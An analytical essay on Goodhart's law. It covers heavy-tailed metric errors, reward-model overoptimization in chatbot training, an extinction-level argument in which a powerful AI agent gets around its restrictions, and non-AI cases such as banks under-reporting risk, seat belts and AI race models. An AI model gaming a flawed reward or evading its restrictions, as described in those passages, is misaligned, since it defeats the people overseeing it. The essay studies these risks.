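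When a design has an extremely high score, the most likely explanation depends on the tails of the distributions of safety and error. Suppose safety and error are independent and normal with the same standard deviation, and the score is six of those standard deviations above average. Then a design with three standard deviations of extra safety and three of error is about 8,000 times as likely as an average design with six of error, so some of the high score reflects real safety. But if error has a heavy tail and safety doesn't, the most likely explanation is a single enormous error, and the score is almost no evidence about the design.

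A crude example shows how this affects selection. Suppose the true safety of designs is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a test measures it perfectly for 999 designs in every 1,000. For the other one, a recording fault adds a random amount between 200 and a million points to its score.

| Designs selected | Average true safety |
|---|---|
| All | 50 |
| Top 10% | 94.6 |
| Top 3% | 96.9 |
| Top 1% | 94.6 |
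| Top 0.2% | 75 |
| Top 0.1% | 50 |

Selecting the top 3% gives nearly the best possible result, but the top 0.1% consists entirely of faulty scores and is no better than a random selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a smoother version of this result. When the goal has an upper limit and the score's error is independent of the goal and follows a power law, the expected goal rises as selection tightens, then falls back to its level without selection. Score and goal also become negatively correlated among the top scorers, because the average size of a power-law error above some minimum is proportional to that minimum. A bad design needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top group, so on average it also exceeds the cut-off by more.

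Selection does less harm with other combinations of goal and error. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors are exponential, a common distribution with a thinner tail than a power law, the expected goal levels off instead of falling, and it does so close to the maximum if the errors are small. If the goal and the errors both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail largely determines the highest scores. When the goal has the heavier tail, the metric becomes an excellent guide at the extreme, because the options with the highest scores are nearly always exceptional on the goal itself.

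### Errors that favour bad options

Choosing the option with the highest score can give a worse result than choosing at random if the metric overrates the worst options most. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers from a chatbot. A good answer has a true quality of 0.9 and a mediocre one 0.6, and the chatbot produces each 49% of the time. The other 2% of the time it produces a bad answer, with a quality of 0.4, which has a feature that the scoring system overrates. The good answer scores 0.62, the mediocre one 0.48 and the bad one 0.64, so the bad answer is chosen whenever it is among the candidates.

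The bad answer scores highest on this metric, although the metric looks sound on ordinary answers, where the good one scores well above the mediocre one. If a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its expected quality is as follows.

| Answers generated | Chance of keeping the bad answer | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
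| 19 | 32% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Using the metric to pick the best of four answers gives a better result than taking a single answer, but picking from nineteen gives a slightly worse result, and picking from a hundred gives a much worse one. A developer who validated the metric on a few dozen answers might never have seen the bad type of answer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang report a similar failure in a simulation of a recommendation algorithm. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how far its recommendations would shift the user's tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, yet the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, against 56,539 for the best version. They don't claim that their toy model describes real recommender systems, but it does show that a correlation of 0.8 across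 all the options is weak evidence of how well the top-scoring option meets the goal.

They also construct a case in which the metric's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true quality, differing only in that worse options have heavier-tailed errors. As selection tightens, the expected quality of the selected options falls without limit. An auditor who checked the metric for bias and noise at each level of quality would find nothing wrong and would have to study the rare, very large errors to see the danger.

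### Four outcomes in the limit

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts these possibilities by what happens to the expected value of the goal as the cut-off rises without limit. The table gives the paper's definitions and the main cases in which each outcome occurs.

| Outcome | The goal in the limit | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum, and the metric stays informative | Independent errors; heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed discrepancy |
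| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although its correlation with the metric fades to zero | Goal and discrepancy both normal |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Independent errors; light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed discrepancy |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed discrepancy, with the largest errors on the worst options |

Papers define "strong" and "weak" Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it strong when score and goal are negatively correlated among top scorers. Their power-law case, in which the goal falls back to its average but no lower, would count as weak under the later definition.

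The hundred reactor designs are an example of the benign outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this outcome still holds when the two normal variables are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The condition matters because the numerator of the earlier fraction becomes Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ), which can be negative when errors are large and favour unsafe designs. Suppose plants with few sensors are less safe and also record fewer faults. If true safety has a standard deviation of 0.5, the error has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.8, then a plant that appears 32 times safer than the typical one is on average about 3 times more dangerous, even though both variables have light tails.

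The evidence for the strong outcome is two constructed examples, one by Majka and El-Mhamdi and the earlier one that would escape an audit. Both are designed so that the largest errors occur where the goal is low. They prove that strong Goodhart is possible, but they aren't evidence of how common it is. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of what happens with independent errors, so heavier tails are not always worse.

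All four outcomes are limits, so they don't show how much selection it takes for problems to start. An agency choosing among a dozen reactor designs may be far from the limit. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for moderate selection, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal, can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would then justify narrowing the options to about the top half, but no further, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

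That is far too strict as a general rule, since it would exclude nearly every competitive examination. It fits cases where the goal has a ceiling and the errors have a heavy tail. With normal distributions, a correlation of 0.71 was enough to make the top-scoring of 100 designs, or even of a million, a sensible choice. In one of their own examples, where goal and discrepancy both follow power laws, the rule would put the danger point at selecting about 1 option in 256, but the harm appears only at about 1 in 4 million. The rule is better used as a warning that a high correlation doesn't make extreme selection safe.

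### Experiments with reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from training language models. Developers want a chatbot to give answers people like, but asking people about every answer is expensive. So they train a second system, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the chatbot to get high scores from it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens to real quality as this optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and defined its score, the "gold" reward, as the goal. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and used the smaller models' scores as the metric.

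They then optimised a chatbot in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers. In both cases, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the metric went on rising. The curves fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

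reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from where they started (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The coefficient α describes the early gains and β the damage from going too far. For best-of-n, the formula implies that quality peaks at a distance of α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose the formula.

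Larger reward models did less damage, mainly because β fell as they grew. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but did not overshoot faster.

Regressional Goodhart alone cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for E[G | M = m] as above and point out that it implies the goal always rises with the metric. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between metric and goal breaks down under unfamiliar conditions. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not separate it from other kinds of dependence between error and quality.

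The measurements from these experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because the experiments used GPT-3-generation models and another model stood in for the humans. The gold reward could not capture mistakes people make when judging answers, and Gao and colleagues thought their chatbots were too weak to manipulate the metric deliberately. The shape of the curve has held up better than the coefficients. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods that use human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law in 2022 for the effect of more preference data.

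Later work has also tried to delay the peak, for example by collecting fresh human judgements and retraining the reward model as the chatbot changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar pattern. In their formula, the benefit of splitting the optimisation into k rounds is proportional to log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

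### Would extreme optimisation cause extinction?

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) states the hypothesis that selection, taken far enough, would cause human extinction, and calls it *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. In its weak version, virtually any goal that people specify for an AI agent would lead to extinction if the agent pursued it "to the extreme". A quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation would cause extinction and how that amount depends on the goal.

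The argument they examine has four steps:

1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define exactly.
2. An agent with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. People need their bodies and their environment to survive, so enough disruption would kill them.
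4. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail, because it could act through other people, build copies or tools, disable the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw.

A theorem that Neth discusses supports part of this. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that when resources are limited and an optimiser maximises a proxy that covers only some of the things that matter, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Neth adds that this leaves people worse off than they are now if the proxy omits something so valuable that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. Nearly everyone would value human survival that much. But the theorem covers only the end point of the optimisation, not how long it takes to get there, and it assumes an optimiser that faces no restrictions, so it doesn't bear on the fourth step.

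Kovarik and colleagues do not say whether the hypothesis is true. A mathematical model that could test the argument would need to represent all of its steps. It would have to treat human values as more than simple labels, include human extinction as a possible outcome, and give the agent the ability to take apart nearly anything and at least one realistic way around its restrictions. They suspect that any such model would be too complex to analyse rigorously. Experiments might require building the potentially dangerous systems themselves. They conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be undetectable with current scientific methods.

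Even the weak version would not imply that extinction is likely, because arbitrarily powerful optimisation may be impossible in practice. A forecast would need the quantitative version, which nobody has. The hypothesis also concerns an agent that acts on the world to satisfy its goal, whereas a regulator uses a metric to choose among reactor designs. The regulator may choose a design that is less safe than it looks, but that choice doesn't give anyone a reason to cause a catastrophe.

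### How much of the gain survives

Most selection in practice is limited, and limited selection usually keeps much of its benefit. With normal distributions and independent errors, choosing by the metric achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the correlation between metric and goal. In the example with 100 designs, that share is 71% of the gain from a perfect metric, with gains measured in powers of ten. Neth likewise accepts that a proxy can be *locally valid*, meaning that improving it also improves the goal as long as conditions stay close to present ones.

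Reducing the discrepancy makes the score more accurate and the selected design safer. If the standard deviation of the error were halved, the best-scoring of the 100 designs would appear about 25 times safer than the typical design and would actually be about 13 times safer. The safest design is 18 times safer than the typical one, so reducing the error further would add little.

An engineer could halve the error by using one better test or by averaging four tests with independent errors. Averaging helps less when the tests share errors, as with barriers that share a cause of failure. If the errors in each pair of tests have a correlation of 0.5, choosing by the average of four gives a design about 10 times safer instead of 13. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar remedy for reward models, training several and using their disagreement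 as a sign of uncertainty. Neth cautions that even a large set of proxies can miss something that nobody knows how to measure.

Another remedy is to stop optimising before performance on the true goal starts to fall. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot had much the same effect as stopping early. But they could see when performance peaked because they had the gold reward to compare with. Neth points out that this strategy requires people to know whether things are getting better or worse, and someone trying to prevent a rare catastrophe usually can't tell.

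Such a person can instead decide in advance how hard to select. An engineer could take the three best-scoring of the 100 designs and pick one at random or on grounds unrelated to the score. If the errors are normal, this loses little, since the chosen design is still about 6 times safer than the typical one, instead of 8. If the errors are like the recording faults, selecting less hard helps a great deal, since a random choice from the top 3% has an average safety of 96.9, compared with 50 for the top 0.1%.

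## How people respond to a targeted metric

When a regulator sets a target for a risk metric, banks, drivers and terrorists may change their behaviour in ways that break the metric's link with the catastrophe. A reactor design can't react in this way to the test an engineer uses to rank it. Sometimes the metric improves but the stage it stands for does not, as when a bank reports less risk while making the same loans. Better measurement of the stage can reveal this. In other cases the stage does improve, but people respond by making another stage worse, as a driver might by going faster in a safer car. Better measurement of the car's safety would not reveal the added risk, because the original measurement was correct.

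### Value at risk

Banks commonly summarise the risk of their trading as *value at risk*, the loss that they should have only a stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99% value at risk of $50 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100, but the figure does not reflect how much more it could lose.

Suppose a trader holds a position with a 6% chance of losing 10 and no other possible loss. Its 95% value at risk is 10, because the metric ignores only the worst 5% of outcomes and the loss has a 6% chance of happening. A position with a 4% chance of losing 1,000 and no other possible loss has a 95% value at risk of zero, because the chance of losing anything is below 5%. If told to reduce value at risk, the trader could swap the first position for the second. The metric would fall from 10 to zero, while the expected loss would rise from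 0.6 to 40.

Adding up the values at risk of separate desks can understate the value at risk of the whole bank. If two desks each have an independent 4% chance of losing 1,000, each has a 95% value at risk of zero. Together they have a 7.8% chance of losing at least 1,000, so the bank's 95% value at risk is 1,000.

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) derives how a rational investment manager would act under a value-at-risk limit. The manager wants to be as well off as possible at some future date, but must keep the probability of ending below a floor at or under a level α. The best strategy is to invest for good outcomes much as usual, and to buy enough protection to stay at the floor in moderately bad ones. The manager leaves the worst outcomes, with a total probability of exactly α, unprotected because they are the most expensive to insure against and the limit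 doesn't require it.

A simple example shows how the worst losses can grow when a manager meets a risk limit. A fund has a 6% chance of a slump that costs it 15 and a 4% chance of a crash that costs it 30. Its manager must keep the chance of losing more than 10, which is now 10%, below 5%. She buys insurance that pays 5 in a slump and funds it by selling insurance that costs her 7.5 in a crash. At fair prices, each is worth 0.3. A slump now costs the fund only 10, so the chance of losing more than 10 falls to 4% and she complies. The expected loss is unchanged, but a crash now costs 37.5.

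In the full model, the manager also gives up some gains in good outcomes to pay for the protection, so the effect is smaller. In the cases that Basak and Shapiro calculated, losses in the worst outcomes were 1% to 10% larger than those of a manager with no limit. They were often two to ten times as large as under a rule that caps the expected size of losses instead of their probability, though this ratio depends on how strict the cap is. The increase relative to having no limit is awkward for a regulator, because the limit is supposed to prevent such losses.

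Later models weaken this conclusion. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden price jumps and finds that they lead the manager to insure against more outcomes, which reduces the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that managers with these limits tend to make markets calmer, as regulators intended, though not always. A limit on value at risk therefore isn't necessarily harmful, but it gives a manager no reason to care how bad the worst 1% or 5% of outcomes are, and those are the outcomes that matter for a banking collapse.

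### When banks estimate their own risk

In these models, managers report their risk honestly. But a bank whose own estimates determine how much capital it must hold can also comply by lowering the estimates. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which someone creates errors where they are most profitable. In selection without strategy, the errors exist before anyone chooses among the options.

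Banks have different reasons to understate their risk, so a supervisor can't correct their reports by adding back the same proportion for each. Suppose a strong bank has a true default risk of 4% on its loans and reports 3.8%, while a weak bank that is desperate to save capital has a true risk of 5% and reports 3.5%. The weak bank looks safer, and no uniform correction will put the two in the right order.

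The best evidence comes from Germany. The international banking rules known as Basel I set a fixed capital charge for most loans to companies. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let a bank base the charge on its own estimate of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, if supervisors had approved its model. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose this option. These banks made about half of the loans in the study's data.

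Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. A firm might therefore borrow from two of these banks when only one bank's estimate of the firm's chance of default determined how much capital that bank had to hold. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital.

The estimates that counted were also too low in absolute terms. Between 2008 and 2012, they averaged 1.8%, while actual default rates on those loans ran from 2.1% to 3.0% a year. For loans whose estimates did not count, the average estimate was 2.6% and actual rates ran from 1.9% to 2.6%. The financial crisis can't easily explain a bias that appears in only one group of loans at the same banks. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates (8.8% on average, against 7.9%), which suggests they knew these loans were no safer, although the interest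 figures cover only a small part of the sample.

The bias was largest where it saved the most capital. Under the rules, the capital charge rose steeply with estimated risk for very safe borrowers and more gently for risky ones, so lowering a low estimate slightly saved more capital than lowering a high one by the same amount. The table divides the loans into four equal groups by reported risk.

| Reported chance of default | Actual rate ÷ reported rate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required at actual default rates |
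|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have required these banks to hold another €34.7 billion of capital against the loans, 76% more than they had to hold. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year.

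Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when banks moved them to the new system, so there is little sign that anyone altered old figures. But for loans made in the year after the reform, estimates understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and one point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. A likely explanation is that loan officers stopped entering unfavourable impressions of borrowers into the model once those impressions cost the bank money. Behn and colleagues call this "akin to Goodhart's law" and say explicitly that their paper isn't about outright fraud.

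The approved models were, if anything, slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. A supervisor who checked only whether riskier borrowers got higher estimates would have found no problem. But the capital rule also depended on the level of the estimates, which was wrong. The banks that used the new system increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't, so the largest banks grew with a thinner cushion against losses than the regulator had intended.

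### Wrong at the worst time

Trading desks offer a quicker test, because a bank's estimate of its risk for the next day can be compared with that day's losses. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted how often large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe lost more than their reported value at risk. With a 99% figure and 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank that estimates its risk accurately and reports it honestly should have losses above that figure 0.63 times a quarter on average.

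The banks overstated their risk in calm years and understated it badly in the crisis. The average was 0.09 in 2002–06, 1.52 in 2007–09 and 0.15 in 2010–13. The errors nearly cancelled over the full 497 bank-quarters from 2002 to 2013, so the overall average of 0.54 looks excellent.

A crisis surprises honest banks too, so that pattern alone isn't evidence of strategy. Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, after allowing for each bank's usual record. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these breaches in the following quarter, about twice the average number. The link was stronger after the bank's share price had done poorly and when the whole financial system was under stress. At those times, raising new capital costs a bank the most and supervisors most need to know which banks are in trouble.

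A bank might still have a poor model that loses it money and understates its risk. To distinguish poor models from strategy, the researchers used a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more breaches in a year moves from a "green" to a "yellow" zone, which brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. After that, it has less to lose from another breach. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because banks with five breaches may have worse models than banks with four. The researchers reply that model quality is unlikely to change sharply at exactly five breaches, and their results hold after adjusting for earlier breaches.

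Banks could plausibly understate their risk on purpose, because the penalty is small. Supervisors set a bank's capital requirement for trading by multiplying its reported ten-day value at risk by a number that starts at three and rises to at most four after ten breaches. Suppose a bank's true figure is $100 million. If it reports honestly, it must hold $300 million. If it reports $50 million, it must hold only $150 million at first, and $200 million even at the maximum multiplier. The multiplier alone can't make a large understatement more expensive than honest reporting, so supervisors need other deterrents, such as closer scrutiny.

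### Simple and complicated ratios

If banks can manipulate a complicated measure of risk, a cruder one might work better. The *risk-weighted capital ratio* divides a bank's capital by its assets, with safer assets given less weight. The *leverage ratio* divides capital by total assets, however risky they are. Suppose a bank has capital of 4, assets of 100 and an average risk weight of 50%. Its leverage ratio is 4% and its risk-weighted ratio is 8%. If the bank then changes its models so that the average weight falls to 25%, its risk-weighted ratio doubles to 16% with the same capital and assets, while its leverage ratio stays at 4%.

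*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England economists, argued for simpler financial regulation. A dog catches a Frisbee by following a rule of thumb, not by solving equations of motion, and Haldane and Madouros thought regulators had made crises harder to catch by adding ever more detail. In a simple comparison of bank failures since 2007, they found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor.

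Other studies support using the leverage ratio for large banks. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, analysed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio predicted the failure of large banks better than the risk-weighted ratio did, while both ratios helped to predict the failure of smaller ones. Aikman et al. found that simple indicators, including leverage, often did better than complex ones at predicting which large banks in several countries would fail in the crisis. However, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in some circumstances.

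Manipulation is one explanation for the leverage ratio's good record at large banks, the ones with their own models. Another, based on simulations Aikman et al. report, is that simple methods tend to perform better when there is little data to estimate a model from and extreme losses are fairly common. A complicated measure could therefore do worse even if every bank were honest.

Neither explanation shows that the leverage ratio would predict as well if regulators relied on it. The Basel rules before the crisis based capital requirements on risk-weighted assets, so banks had less reason to manage their leverage. A bank that must meet only a leverage ratio can replace safe loans with risky ones that pay more. Basel I had a similar problem, because riskier assets in the same group earned more but needed no more capital. A regulator can make this harder by requiring both ratios. In the example,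 swapping the original assets for loans with a 100% weight leaves the leverage ratio at 4% but cuts the risk-weighted ratio from 8% to 4%. Lowering the risk weights raises the risk-weighted ratio but doesn't change the leverage ratio.

### When the stage improves and people respond

Now suppose the metric is accurate and the stage has really improved. An agency has halved c, the probability that a threat causes a catastrophe, and people who feel safer have become less careful about g, the probability that the catastrophe becomes global. If nothing else changes, P = c × g and

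new P ÷ old P = (new c ÷ old c) × (new g ÷ old g)

The total falls only if this product is less than one, so g must rise by a smaller factor than c falls. If c halves, the total falls if g less than doubles. In every row of the table, c has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05, and P was 0.02 before the change.

| g after the response | P | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no response) | 0.010 | Down 50% |
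| 0.3 | 0.015 | Down 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | Up 25% |

An agency that tracked only c would report a 50% improvement in all four cases. If it also tracked g, it could see the rise in g, but it would have to rule out a technical side effect or a change in the mix of threats before attributing that rise to people's choices.

Because g is a probability, it can't rise above one, which limits how large an offset can be. Starting from 0.2, it can grow at most fivefold, so cutting c by more than a factor of five lowers the total however carelessly people respond. If g starts at 0.8, merely halving c is enough to guarantee a fall of at least 37.5%. Offsets are therefore most dangerous when the later barriers are working well, since those barriers have the most to lose. (The limit covers only this one chain. People may also take more risks of the kind that start new ones.)

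### Seat belts

The classic case of an offset is the American car safety rules of 1966, which required seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the rules, but the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers' behaviour had cancelled almost all the benefit. He told the Chicago Booth Review (2016) that he had asked his research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and the assistant couldn't find any benefit. Peltzman argued that belts encourage reckless driving by making a crash less harmful to the driver. His data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but increased pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents.

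Deaths equal the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of death in a crash. If deaths would be 20% higher without the safety devices, then the devices cut the chance of death in a crash by a factor of 1.2, and drivers would have to crash 20% more often to cancel the gain.

Later researchers mostly found a much smaller response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset in similar data, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on actual belt use across US states, which had passed belt laws at different times. They found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive worse.

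If wearing seat belts made drivers more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die, because belts don't protect people outside the car. Researchers have found little sign of such an increase.

Cohen and Einav found that seat belts saved significantly fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had claimed. This alone isn't evidence that drivers offset the benefit by driving less carefully, because the agency may have overestimated how well belts protect people in a crash. For example, careful drivers may have been the first to wear belts, which would have made belts look more effective than they were. Careful owners can bias estimates for smoke alarms in the same way.

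The finding has held up in later data. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) reproduced the original result, that seat belt laws were associated with a 4% to 6% fall in deaths among vehicle occupants between 1983 and 1997, and then added data up to 2019. According to an entry in FORRT's replication database, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, the updated estimate is a 5% to 9% fall for the stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

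Full offsets do seem to happen in some settings. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* studied Formula One racing and estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This is believable because racing drivers know exactly how their cars have changed, can judge how much faster they can now go, and win races by going faster. A commuter who buckles up may hardly think about the belt again, and gains a minute or two at most by speeding. So the mechanism Peltzman described seems to exist, but its effect on ordinary roads seems smaller than he claimed. How far other safety measures resemble either case has to be judged individually, by asking whether people notice the protection and what they gain by taking more risk.

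### Attackers who choose their target

Drivers who offset a safety measure aren't trying to cause harm, but terrorists are, and they can respond to a defence by attacking somewhere else. After 2001, American agencies ranked possible targets with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argued that methods based on this formula can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk the most. In the formula, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does.

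The formula treats the threat to each target as fixed, although the threat depends on what the defender does. Suppose an attacker will strike one of two equally valuable buildings. An attack would succeed with probability 0.6 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so the attacker chooses the first. The defender then hardens the first building, which lowers the chance of success there to 0.3. The attacker switches to the second, so the chance of a successful attack falls only to 0.5, or by a sixth, whereas the formula, with the threat held fixed, implies that the risk has halved. Lowering the chance of success at the first building below 0.5 achieved nothing. Spreading the same total reduction over both buildings, so that each stood at 0.4, would have cut the attacker's chance of success by a third.

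A defence can also make matters worse if the attacker and the defender care about different things. Suppose this attacker wants only to succeed, while a successful attack would kill 100 people in the first building and 300 in the second. Before the hardening, an attack has an expected toll of 60 deaths. Afterwards, the attacker switches to the second building and the expected toll rises to 150.

Multiplying average probabilities can even rank targets in the wrong order, because attackers tend to strike when a target is weak. At a stadium, for example, the probability of an attack and the probability that it succeeds might both be 0.8 in half of all weeks and 0.2 in the rest. Each averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. A station where both are always 0.55 scores about 0.30 and looks more dangerous. But the stadium's true average is 0.34, because attacks there are most likely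 in the weeks when they are most likely to succeed.

One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim that the formula sets priorities correctly. Toy examples like these don't show that any other method would work on a national scale, as the formula's supporters have complained. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox and colleagues favour an alternative in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and takes those responses into account when choosing one.

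But that method assumes that attackers know how well each target is defended and are willing to switch, and some aren't willing. If half of all attackers care only about the first building and the other half will go wherever their chances are best, hardening the first building so that an attack there succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6 lowers the average chance of success to 0.4. The average would be 0.3 if no attackers switched and 0.5 if all of them were fully flexible. Some attackers may also give up if hardening makes success unlikely enough everywhere.

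### Races

In a technology race, competitors respond to safety improvements. Each may want to avoid a disaster but also wants to win, and safer technology makes hurrying less risky. Economists and political scientists, including Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, have built models of such races, often with advanced AI in mind.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that must choose between racing to build superintelligent AI and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version, a country that races is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, and a country that pauses neither gains nor loses anything. Racing is worthwhile if 85% of the value of winning exceeds 15% of the loss from a catastrophe. The table shows what happens if engineers reduce the risk of catastrophe from racing to 5%.

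| Value of winning ÷ cost of catastrophe | Risk when racing is 15% dangerous | Risk when racing is 5% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% (races) | 5% (races) |
| 0.1 | 0% (pauses) | 5% (races) |
| 0.02 | 0% (pauses) | 0% (pauses) |

The metric, the danger of a racing programme, falls by two-thirds in every row. Total risk falls in the first row, where the country was going to race anyway, and is unchanged in the last, where it still prefers to pause. It rises only in the middle row, where the old danger had kept the country from racing. Whether a safer technology raises total risk depends on which row matches what the real competitors want, rather than on the technology itself.

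Competitors can also vary how careful they are. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which precautions slow a team down and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Suppose one team leads its only rival by 0.3 units of progress. Each team chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1, which reduces its progress by s. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's level. Each team values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.

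The rival can overtake by choosing precautions just below s − 0.3. It would then win and avoid disaster with a probability of about s − 0.3, which is also its expected value. If it stays behind, its expected value is half of s. Overtaking is better when s is above 0.6, so the leader can set s no higher than 0.6 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

If the technology becomes 20% less dangerous at every level of precautions, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × (1 − s). The rival has less to fear from cutting corners and, by the same calculation, will overtake whenever s is above 0.35. The leader therefore has to drop to that level, and the chance of disaster rises to 0.8 × 0.65, or 52%, so in this example a modest improvement in safety is worse than none. Larger improvements do help, because the leader never needs to go below 0.3, where the rival can't overtake even with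 no precautions. The chance of disaster is 35% if the technology is 50% less dangerous, and 14% if it is 80% less dangerous.

These figures depend on both teams knowing how far ahead the leader is and how dangerous the technology is, which real competitors may not. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence, from people playing a simplified race, that the trailing team is the one that takes risks with safety.

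*Racing to Ruin* (2026) asks when firms will stop pushing a technology further. In its basic version, a firm that stops is no longer exposed to the danger, and technology that is more dangerous at every level always makes the race shorter. By the same logic, making it uniformly safer prolongs the race. The answer changes if the danger remains after firms stop, as it might if they keep running the systems they have already built. Firms then stop once

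proportional gain in profit from the next step ≤ increase in yearly risk from that step ÷ (interest rate + present yearly risk)

Suppose the interest rate is 3%, the present risk is 7% a year, and the next step would add 0.4 percentage points. The firm goes ahead if the step would raise its profit by more than 0.4 ÷ (3 + 7), or 4%. If safety work cuts the present risk to 1% but leaves the next step as dangerous as before, the threshold rises to 0.4 ÷ (3 + 1), or 10%. The safer technology makes the firm more cautious because it has more expected future profit to lose. If the work instead makes the next step much safer but does little about existing systems, the firm will go further than it otherwise would have.

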